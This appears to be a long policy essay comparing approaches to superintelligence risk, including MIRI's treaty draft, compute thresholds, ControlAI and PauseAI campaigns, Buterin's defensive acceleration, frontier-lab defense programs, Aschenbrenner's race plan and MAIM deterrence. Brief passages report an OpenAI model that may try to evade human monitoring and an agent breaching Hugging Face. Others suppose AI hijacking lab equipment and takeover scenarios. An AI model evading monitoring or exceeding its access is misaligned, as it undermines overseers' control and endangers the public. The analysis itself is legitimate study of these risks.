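MIRI has worked out the agreement that states would sign in more detail than other campaigners have. Under its draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council and could add other powerful states later. Countries that joined the agreement would get security guarantees and access to permitted AI, while those that refused might face sanctions.

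The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still make specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

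To enforce these limits, the coalition would first find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It would then track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

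The number 16 makes sense if each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would then need about two years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a banned model. But it could reach the lower limit in about a week, and someone with many hidden clusters could do much more.

The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^24 does today (3^4.2 is about 100). Developers could then train a model at the edge of what the agreement forbids without having to ask anyone. A single discovery could make this possible much sooner. The transformer, the design behind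 today's language models, reduced the necessary operations by a factor of about seven.

The coalition would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They say they dislike restricting research. Their reasoning is sound if the trend in algorithms continues, but the ban makes the agreement much more intrusive than a limit on data centers, because inspectors would need to interview scientists and judge which ideas they may pursue.

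The draft is vaguest about states that refuse to comply. The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could then use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. Disrupting a nuclear power's project could start the kind of war a halt is supposed to prevent. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low, but that rating seems to depend on nearly every powerful state joining willingly.

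Leaders could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a long record of success, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and states could prevent misuse. A cautious, internationally monitored project would then continue development. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but want an agreement that can last longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

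### A Narrow Path

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, has a different order. In the first phase, individual countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, countries build international institutions to keep rivalry or a rogue project from undoing the national measures. In the third, scientists learn to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that people can control.

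The order matters because a country can start on ControlAI's plan without waiting for China. MIRI partly addresses the problem of waiting, since it would also introduce its agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures.

One plan would end after twenty years, and MIRI's would end once researchers had met its conditions. A twenty-year limit is easy to understand and gives researchers a deadline, but alignment might take ten years or fifty. MIRI's conditions fit the problem better, but someone has to judge whether researchers have met them, and governments that benefited from the restrictions could always say that the science wasn't ready.

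### Objections to a halt

Amodei calls a halt infeasible. Scher and colleagues agree that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign their agreement, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. But Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and still opposes a halt, so understanding the danger is not enough. Leaders would also have to believe that a halt would work and that rivals would keep to it.

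The campaigners have a stronger case when they argue that the obstacle is collective. A press release from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Hassabis has said something similar. If they mean it, a proposal that lets each side check on the other addresses their main reason for continuing.

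Another objection is that a halt would help authoritarian states. This objection is strong against a unilateral American pause, but MIRI's draft agreement would require China to stop too. The draft still gives up the American lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and a secret Chinese project would become more dangerous if everyone else had stopped. They concede that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement.

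A halt could also give governments new powers to watch scientists and control computing. Scher and colleagues answer that continuing the race is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Those numbers are a guess, but the comparison is fair, because inspectors who answer to several rival states would have less power than whoever owned such a system.

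A stronger objection to a halt is that people would lose the benefits of more advanced AI. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep The Future Human* (2025) that "Tool AI" could provide almost everything people want. He means systems that people can control because they don't combine high autonomy, generality and capability. MIRI would also allow narrow AI for medicine. But nobody knows how much slower medical progress would be without more general systems.

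The case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose that a 20-year halt cuts the risk from 10 to 2 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 640 million lives on average. About 1.2 billion people will die during those 20 years at the present rate, so the halt would be a mistake only if advanced AI could save more than half of them. If the halt cuts the risk from 10 to just 9 percent, it saves 80 million lives, and AI would have to prevent only about one in fifteen of the 1.2 billion deaths. Counting future generations makes the case for a halt much stronger, but supporters still need to show that a halt would greatly reduce the danger, which is harder than showing that the danger is 10 percent.

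### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI spent most of its history on alignment research, but it now thinks nobody will solve alignment in time. According to MIRI (2024), it began to reduce this research in late 2020 and turned to public awareness and policy in 2023, because it had concluded that alignment research, its own included, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster.

The change is visible in its budget. MIRI (2025) projected spending of about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. The research figure includes most of its policy work, and MIRI says it still supports a small amount of technical alignment research. Its communications team had about seven full-time employees and planned to hire more. Total spending had changed much less. It ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024, and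 was about $7.1 million in 2025.

MIRI made this change despite having two decades of experience in alignment research and not knowing whether the donors who had funded that research would fund publicity. Its first fundraiser in six years reached only 57 percent of its $6 million target. MIRI says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

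MIRI sacrificed less than it might seem, because it had already stopped believing in its old program. The change has also brought in money since. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. But MIRI changed direction years before these gifts, so the hope of getting them explains little of its decision. Its conduct is strong evidence that it ranks a halt first.

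### How the other groups spend their effort

ControlAI spends its money on reaching lawmakers and the public. ControlAI (2026) reports that fewer than 15 people produced its results up to January 2026. They briefed more than 200 parliamentarians, worked with video makers, and built online tools that more than 30,000 people used to contact lawmakers about superintelligence. About half of the British lawmakers they briefed went on to support the campaign. By May 2026 it had 125 supporters in the United Kingdom, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, according to *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*

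These numbers are impressive for a small group, but the statement the lawmakers signed is milder than ControlAI's own aim, and a lawmaker could sign it and still oppose a ban. The signatories warn that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and they ask the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

ControlAI claims in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that $50 million a year would give it a real chance of winning an international prohibition within a few years. That sum is less than AI groups spent on the 2026 congressional elections. ControlAI put the chance at 10 percent, but commenters on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* pointed to a footnote where the group admits that its probabilities come mostly from "gut feeling". Another commenter warned that raising awareness can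 backfire, since earlier warnings about AI led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that learns how powerful superintelligence could be might decide to build it first.

ControlAI backs partial measures if they don't weaken a country relative to its rivals. One of its supporters proposed amending a British cybersecurity bill to recognize superintelligence as a threat. But ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a domestic ban on data centers "unilateral disarmament", because data centers have many other uses. The group does want countries to ban superintelligence itself without waiting for others, arguing that an uncontrollable system endangers whoever builds it.

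MIRI also supports measures short of a halt. It helped with the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, and if a halt is impossible for now, it wants governments to first build the means to carry one out. PauseAI organized the 2025 letter in which sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety commitment. Better safety reports would not stop frontier development, but getting a company to keep a commitment is easier than getting a treaty, and it gives volunteers an achievable goal.

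PauseAI's spending reveals little about its priorities, because it relies mostly on volunteers, has a small paid staff, and could not have used the same people to do alignment research. Stop AI's members have made larger personal sacrifices. Police have arrested several of them at protests, and in September 2025 one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. These sacrifices are strong evidence that the members sincerely want a permanent ban, though they don't make the ban a better policy.

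The Future of Life Institute is much richer, mainly because Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. It has also funded alignment research, and it grades the safety practices of companies whose main project it wants to prohibit. World leaders called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls but asked for practical solutions.

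### The Sanders bill

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passed safety laws. On September 3, Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the two sponsors also promise to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but the American pause would not depend on them.

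The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a problem because it includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models arguably do this already. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so a strict regulator could order companies to destroy models that millions of people use, while a lenient one could decide that no system qualifies yet. The other half of the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what campaigners fear.

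Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, so politicians risk little by supporting it. Employees of AI companies risk more, because the bill would stop their employers' most important work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed it.

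Sanders shares MIRI's worry about losing control of AI, but he also objects to a few rich owners deciding everyone's future. In June he proposed a public wealth fund financed by a tax on AI companies' stock. He would probably still object to a superintelligence that was proven safe if the same people owned it.

### Is the treaty a means to alignment?

MIRI is better described as coordination-first than alignment-first. It wants a halt by treaty largely so that researchers have time to solve alignment, and it probably cares as much about alignment as any frontier lab. But it seeks coordination first and devotes most of its staff and money to it. It also favors coordination when the two conflict, since its draft agreement would restrict research on new AI methods even though some of that research might help with alignment.

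PauseAI is also coordination-first, and it too wants development to resume once it is safe. ControlAI is coordination-first as well, although it would start with national bans. The Future of Life Institute's main demand is coordination-first, but it makes public consent a separate condition. The signers of its statement would keep the ban even if scientists solved alignment, as long as most people still didn't want superintelligence. Stop AI would want a ban even if alignment were solved, so its ban can't be a means to solving alignment.

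### The AI Futures Project

Lifland's group is harder to classify. It prefers an international deal, in one of two versions. Its *AI 2040* describes Plan A, which would slow AI development by international agreement as part of a larger set of policies. For Plan S, Lifland refers readers to MIRI's draft agreement. If China refused any deal, the group would accept Plan B, a slow race that includes efforts to slow China down.

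Lifland and colleagues also describe what the United States could do before a deal. The simplest measure would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would stop training. A milder version would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish almost everything from the safety share, so they would gain little by using it for secret work on more capable models. Another option would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research.

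In the long run, the group would prefer a system that limits the risk each company may take. For example, Lifland and colleagues suppose that racing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that good American regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the country ahead of China. With three frontier companies, they would allow each an average risk of about 1 percent a month, which would bring the combined risk to 40 percent in about 17 months (1 − 0.99^51). The numbers are illustrative, but the group badly wants a deal because even its best domestic plan would leave a risk that almost nobody would accept from any other technology.

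The AI Futures Project would try coordination first. Under Plan B, it would keep an American lead and use the time for safety, much as Amodei would. MIRI considers a national race too dangerous even as a fallback. Lifland now agrees with MIRI that the United States should seek a deal to stop, but if China refused, his position would be closer to Amodei's than to MIRI's.

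## Defensive acceleration and societal resilience

Vitalik Buterin shares the campaigners' fear that superintelligent AI could end humanity, but he writes mostly about what people should build. He introduced defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in an essay on techno-optimism in November 2023. The "d" can also stand for "decentralized", "democratic" or "differential". Differential acceleration means speeding up some technologies much more than others, so that protection arrives before the danger. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) observed that the essay combines ideas many people think are in tension, and that it does more than call for stopping or going faster.

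Buterin is reluctant to slow technology down because delays can kill people, for instance when regulators take years to approve a vaccine. He also points out that people have often solved the problems of one technology with a better one. For example, London's air is far cleaner than it was in 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering. He stresses that these improvements took deliberate effort. The ozone layer's recovery also required a treaty in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged it.

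### Technologies that favor defenders

A technology favors defenders when it does much more to protect people than to help anyone attack them. For example, an air filter removes viruses from a room and is useless as a weapon, whereas a technique for altering viruses can help make either a vaccine or a biological weapon.

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes an imaginary epidemic in 2042, when air filters are everywhere and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the epidemic is over in two months.

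These measures work together. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would normally infect three others. If 60 percent of people follow the rules and infect nobody, the average number of new infections per case falls to 1.2 and the disease still spreads. If air filters have also halved transmission, the average falls to 0.6 and the disease dies out. The combination works even though each measure is incomplete and nobody forces the other 40 percent to cooperate.

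Buterin divides defense into four fields:

- Biological defense includes early detection, cheap tests, cleaner indoor air, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities could make from public instructions.
- Cyber defense includes secure chips, software that keeps programs isolated from one another, and formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires.
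- Physical defense includes missile shields, but Buterin puts more weight on infrastructure that works when supply chains fail. He expects disrupted supplies to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Information defense helps people judge what is true. His examples are prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X when users with different politics find them helpful.

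He separates cyber defense from information defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a thief who empties a bank account is an attacker, but people often disagree about which side of a political argument is spreading falsehoods.

### Why he adds decentralization

Buterin thinks easy defense and political freedom support each other. Switzerland's mountains helped its small communities govern themselves. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest party rules, or to accept a protector who then stays in power permanently.

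He also worries that a central authority can itself be dangerous. The World Health Organization, he notes, took years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air. He therefore wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by a single group, such as a company, government or international body. A majority chose the delay in every poll. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that people who want to spread power widely may accept a halt more readily than a monopoly.

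### Liability and an emergency brake

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that there may be too little time. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't build all these defenses soon enough, so they also have to slow the danger down. In his 2025 essay, he proposes two measures in response and would try legal liability first.

Buterin prefers liability partly because detailed rules go out of date. SB 1047's $100 million threshold, for example, already looked fragile because a Chinese company had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million, though he didn't share many critics' view that the bill threatened open-source AI. Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, whatever the technology. He would apply it to users, to companies that offer AI as a service, and to developers. His most original suggestion is to make the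 owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and does catastrophic harm.

Suppose an AI has a 2 percent chance each year of hijacking a laboratory and causing $50 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $1 million a year, and better security would cost $300,000. Liability would give the laboratory a strong reason to buy the security, since it would otherwise pay for none of the harm. The incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because no laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability also does little to restrain militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely culprits if superintelligence ends in disaster.

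If he were convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to reduce the world's available computing power "by ~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period" to give humanity time to prepare. Manufacturers could fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, all sign an authorization each week. The same signatures would cover every device, so nobody could authorize one without authorizing them all. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

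The system is attractive because it would do little harm before anyone used it, and a government could not easily exempt its own army. But if algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, the rate behind MIRI's proposed ban on research, they would be nine times more efficient after two years, which would almost cancel a 90 percent cut in computing power. A 99 percent cut would hold for about four years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but a 90 percent cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, still looks too weak.

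Using the brake would also do more damage now than when he proposed it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure. Power companies and hospitals that relied on AI in data centers would lose it along with everyone else, because the rule that prevents exemptions for armies also prevents exemptions for them.

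### Is Buterin coordination-first under threat?

In an emergency, Buterin would restrict AI before the defenses were ready, so coordination would come before defense. The agreements needed for this would have to come even earlier, because manufacturers can't add a special chip to millions of machines after the danger becomes clear. For such a restriction to be possible in 2030, negotiations would need to be under way now.

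But Buterin wants the restriction largely so that people can build defenses. He calls both liability and the hardware brake "temporary stopgaps", because he expects that within about five years a laptop will do what only a supercomputer can do today. The delay would achieve little unless people used it to improve security and public health. MIRI wants a much longer halt, so that researchers can solve alignment.

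When his aims conflict, he prioritizes keeping power distributed. He accepts a weaker means of slowing AI to leave consumer computers alone. He also rejects Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win the race and then impose limits on China, preferring equal limits for everyone. "Defense-first" describes him reasonably well in normal times, if the label includes his opposition to centralized control. Under threat, he would become coordination-first for a year or two, which helps explain why Convergence Analysis classified his program differently in two papers.

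Buterin's giving supports the first part of that description. In 2021 he received a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, which funded the creation of Balvi and CryptoRelief. CryptoRelief began with India's Covid crisis. Balvi funds vaccines, tests and early-warning systems, and requires its projects to be open source. A windfall is easier to give away than savings, but he could have kept it. He also made his large gift to the Future of Life Institute that year, long before it campaigned to prohibit superintelligence, so the gift is weak evidence that he wants a ban.

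### Resilience without superintelligence

Kapoor and colleagues also emphasize defense, but they start from a different forecast. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, set out an earlier version of their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species.

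They also explained why aligning a model can't prevent much misuse. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the customer is advertising shoes or defrauding pensioners. An email filter or a bank has more information and can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. They argued that restricting AI to a few companies could even make society more fragile, because many people would then depend on the same few systems.

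In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One thinks superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society. The essay includes many AI executives in this group, as well as some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology. The other group treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to protect them from disruption.

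For example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. People who trust in superintelligence tend to ignore the trials, while defenders of the status quo treat their length as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

The organizational slowness that Kapoor and colleagues say delays the effects of AI also delays protection against it. A hospital may need a committee's approval, funding and a weekend with no surgery scheduled before it can replace vulnerable software, while a criminal can use a new model without any of these. Pendleton and colleagues find that the adoption of AI in critical infrastructure is outpacing efforts to guard against its risks. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that this is why institutions need reform, but reforming them is also slow.

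They say resilience is central to their strategy, but their actions don't yet show much evidence of this. They have started a nonprofit research group, STABL, and its first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. That is sensible, because their strategy would need to change if self-improvement were much faster than they expect.

### Early access and large pledges

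The best-funded defensive programs come from the companies that build frontier models. Governments have also contributed; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that automatically find and repair software flaws.

| Program | Money | What defenders get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA, final in August 2025) | $8.5 million in final prizes | Open-source systems for finding and fixing flaws |
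| OpenAI Foundation (pledge of October 2025) | $25 billion, shared with health research | Grants for "AI resilience" |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April 2026) | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations | Early access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI, September 2026) | $1 billion | Subsidized models, training and technical support |

The largest figure, the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, covers both health and AI resilience, although Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, describes all of it as a commitment to societal resilience. The foundation now lists AI resilience as one of three initial programs. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can pay for more defense if OpenAI succeeds commercially.

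"Resilience" is also loosely defined, and the more than 50 experts who gave Woollaston their views did not fully agree on what it means. To a backup team it means restoring a system after an AI agent deletes something, and to a governance team it means having proof to show regulators. So a funder could count much ordinary IT work as resilience.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* is for a more specific group, people who protect essential services. But part of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, which probably costs the company less than customers would pay. For example, if $700 million were access that cost OpenAI 40 percent of its price, the program would cost the company $580 million. Subsidized defenders may also become paying customers.

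OpenAI had commercial reasons to announce the program when it did. The Straits Times (2026) notes in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* that the company had faced more scrutiny since its agent breached Hugging Face. *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that OpenAI unveiled Astra the same day as the program and said the model could at times try to evade human monitoring.

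OpenAI also has a biological program, which offers a specialized model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, May 2026). OpenAI calls this "defensive acceleration" but leaves out decentralization. It decides who may use GPT-Rosalind, whereas Balvi publishes its tools for everyone.

OpenAI has a good reason for the difference. A model that helps design vaccines might also help design a virus, and publishing it would give attackers the same tool. Air filters don't have this problem. Buterin's combination of defense and openness works best for technologies that are nearly useless to attackers, while the most powerful AI tools need someone to control access.

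### What the programs have delivered

In the final of DARPA's contest, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than a human expert would charge.

Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), by OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a later wave of disclosures that some people call "Black October", when engineers were hurrying to repair critical flaws that frontier AI had found in the core infrastructure of the internet.

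Early access helps only if defenders can use the time. Suppose defenders get a model 60 days before attackers have an equally good one. A browser company repairs its software in 10 days and updates its users automatically, so the flaws are fixed before attackers have the model. A water company needs 200 days to install the same kind of repair, so it remains exposed for 140 days after attackers catch up. The published repair may also show attackers where to look. The water company would benefit more from technical support than from a better model.

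Defensive spending is small compared with spending on capabilities. Project Glasswing's $104 million is about 0.13 percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November. OpenAI reportedly told investors in early 2026 that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, or 600 times its pledge to frontline defenders. Some of that computing will run defensive tools, and chips cost far more than software repairs, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priority. Still, many hospitals and water companies have almost no security staff and could use more help.

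Release decisions are a better test, because a company that gives defenders a head start has to delay selling to everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected defenders. Anthropic probably gave up a good deal of revenue, although it also gained publicity and may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. OpenAI had customers using Astra eight days after it announced the Daybreak pledge. A water company can't repair much in eight days, so OpenAI was relying mainly on Astra's safeguards. Anthropic's decision is therefore stronger evidence of concern for defense than OpenAI's.

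### Can defense keep up with attack?

Researchers at MIRI object that defense can't stay ahead in every domain, and that advanced defenses would themselves need aligned AI.

An attacker can choose the weakest domain, so defense has to hold in all of them. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of holding in each of Buterin's four domains, the chance that it holds in all four is only 66 percent (0.9^4). Buterin's historical examples don't remove this worry, because people had years to deal with smog and ozone depletion after the damage became visible, but they might not survive the first attack by a superintelligence.

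One reply is that defenses in different domains can support one another, so a failure in one need not be fatal. False rumors during an epidemic do much less damage if clean air keeps the virus from spreading. An AI that hacks a laboratory's computers still has to get dangerous material past the staff. The calculation above is therefore too pessimistic if an attacker has to defeat several defenses, but not if a single virus is enough.

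Another reply is that many defenses don't need advanced AI. Masks, air filters and stockpiles of food work whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Formal verification can even use an untrusted AI. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program is secure, and a small, simple checker rejects the proof if it is wrong, whatever the AI intended. Engineers still have to specify correctly what "secure" means, and the method doesn't help if the AI persuades someone to grant access.

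Ball adds a difficulty that arises even when AI systems remain under human control. Finding software flaws is today's dual-use ability, and he expects others to follow, each requiring its own urgent effort to help defenders first. These efforts will overlap, so a country that can manage one Black October may struggle if a biological emergency begins before it has finished the software repairs.

A large lead would make defense much harder. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin explained that a small advantage stays small if all AIs' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, but widens if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose one AI starts 10 percent ahead of another. With exponential growth, it is still 10 percent ahead when its rival has become ten times as capable as it was at the start. If each AI's growth rate instead rises in proportion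 to its capability, the leader is 11 times as capable as its rival by that point. Defenders with the second-best AI would be safe under exponential growth, but probably helpless if growth were that much faster.

MIRI's objection is therefore strong when the threat is a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, but much weaker when the threat is criminals using models that defenders also have. Buterin largely accepts this. In 2023 he wrote that no group of people using tools by hand could hold its own against an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. His long-term answer is to merge people with AI, first through tools that keep a person involved at each step, then through brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps finally by uploading human minds. For now, he recommends building AI as tools instead of highly autonomous agents, but the industry has since pursued autonomous agents.

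### Whether anyone is strictly defense-first

Someone who strictly put defense first would compromise on both alignment and coordination to strengthen it. They might give a power company an AI that its developers didn't fully trust, because the company needed it to defend against attackers. They would also oppose a treaty that blocked important defensive research, even if the treaty slowed the most dangerous projects.

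Buterin fails this test because he would cut computing power worldwide in an emergency, which would interrupt much AI-assisted defense. The frontier labs fail it more clearly. Anthropic's defensive work is valuable, but Amodei wants more time mainly for alignment, and OpenAI's defensive program is much smaller than its effort to build and sell new models.

Kapoor and colleagues come closest. They want resilience to become central, doubt that limiting access to AI will work, and would manage dangerous models mostly through the institutions around them. But they still want alignment as part of the defense, and accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. They also expect less from superintelligence than MIRI does, so by their own forecast they lose little by ranking alignment and coordination lower. Only evidence that AI was quickly escaping human control would show whether they would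 still put resilience first.

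## National-security strategists and the pursuit of a lead

Buterin worries about any single AI system getting far ahead of the rest, but many national-security strategists want an American system to do so. Others in the field think that trying to gain such a lead would provoke an attack, or doubt that a lead in AI models would decide much. The strategists agree on little beyond treating advanced AI as a contest between states, mainly the United States and China.

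### Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and bargain later

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays, shortly after OpenAI fired him from its Superalignment team. He argues that the United States should build superintelligence first and then offer its rivals a deal. The argument has five steps, and each has a weak premise.

1. AI that can do a researcher's job arrives around 2027, and automated researchers then fit a decade of progress into a year or less. The weakest premise is the speed. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far from ten times. The date has held up better. Kannegieter (2024) thought Aschenbrenner's assumptions about it needed much more scrutiny, but 2027 now looks reasonable.
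2. Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. This assumes that the owner can turn new designs into working weapons before anyone reacts. Factories and testing take time, and a rival with nuclear missiles can threaten to use them while they still work.
3. Private companies can't guard such a technology, so the US government takes charge by 2027 or 2028. In June 2024, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China's ruling party within 12 to 24 months. In *The Project*, the chapter on the government's role, he adds that competition makes companies neglect safety. The weakest premise is that officials who believe they are in a race would be more careful. So far, the government has settled for the companies' voluntary promises.
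4. The United States spends part of its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner calls the control of much smarter systems an unsolved but solvable problem. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to work on it, but a country two months ahead could not. He therefore needs a larger lead than the 6 to 12 months that American companies have at most, or an easier alignment problem than many researchers expect.
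5. Once rivals see that they can't win, the United States offers to share the benefits and respect their independence if they stop racing. They would have to wait for this offer and then believe it. The promise would come from a country that could soon break it without any penalty, which is the hard case that Patell and Guest examined.

Aschenbrenner puts the deal last because a rival that still hopes to win has little reason to sign. But a rival may prefer a deal long before it is sure of losing. Suppose each side values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, and a deal at 0. A country with a 30 percent chance of winning expects −40 from racing and should take the deal, while the leader, with a 70 percent chance, expects 40 and should refuse.

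The leader's choice changes if the race is likely enough to end with nobody in control of the AI, an outcome worth −100 to each side. If the chance of that outcome is 40 percent, the leader expects −16 from racing (0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 100), so it should take the deal too. In this example, bargaining early is better for the leader whenever the chance of losing control is above about 29 percent. Aschenbrenner's order therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks alignment will probably go well.

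### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a rival might attack long before it received such an offer. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was still running Scale AI at the time. Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

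Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state rushes to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly. For instance, its AI might locate every hidden nuclear submarine or make missile defense so good that rivals could no longer strike back. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not its builders can control the result.

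Rival states also have the means to stop a bid for dominance, because frontier AI depends on large data centers that are hard to hide and easy to damage. A state could begin by spying on the project, then secretly spoil training runs, then attack the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. A government that expects these attacks doesn't make a bid for dominance because it has little to gain from one.

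Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the nuclear standoff and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Most of their advice is about keeping it stable. They say states should tell one another in advance which projects they would respond to, and how. They also say states should build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

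The paper has two companion aims, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips roughly as they track uranium, developers would protect their model weights, and AI companies would screen for dangerous requests, as DNA-synthesis firms already check orders for known pathogens. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, since a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and to admit more foreign AI scientists.

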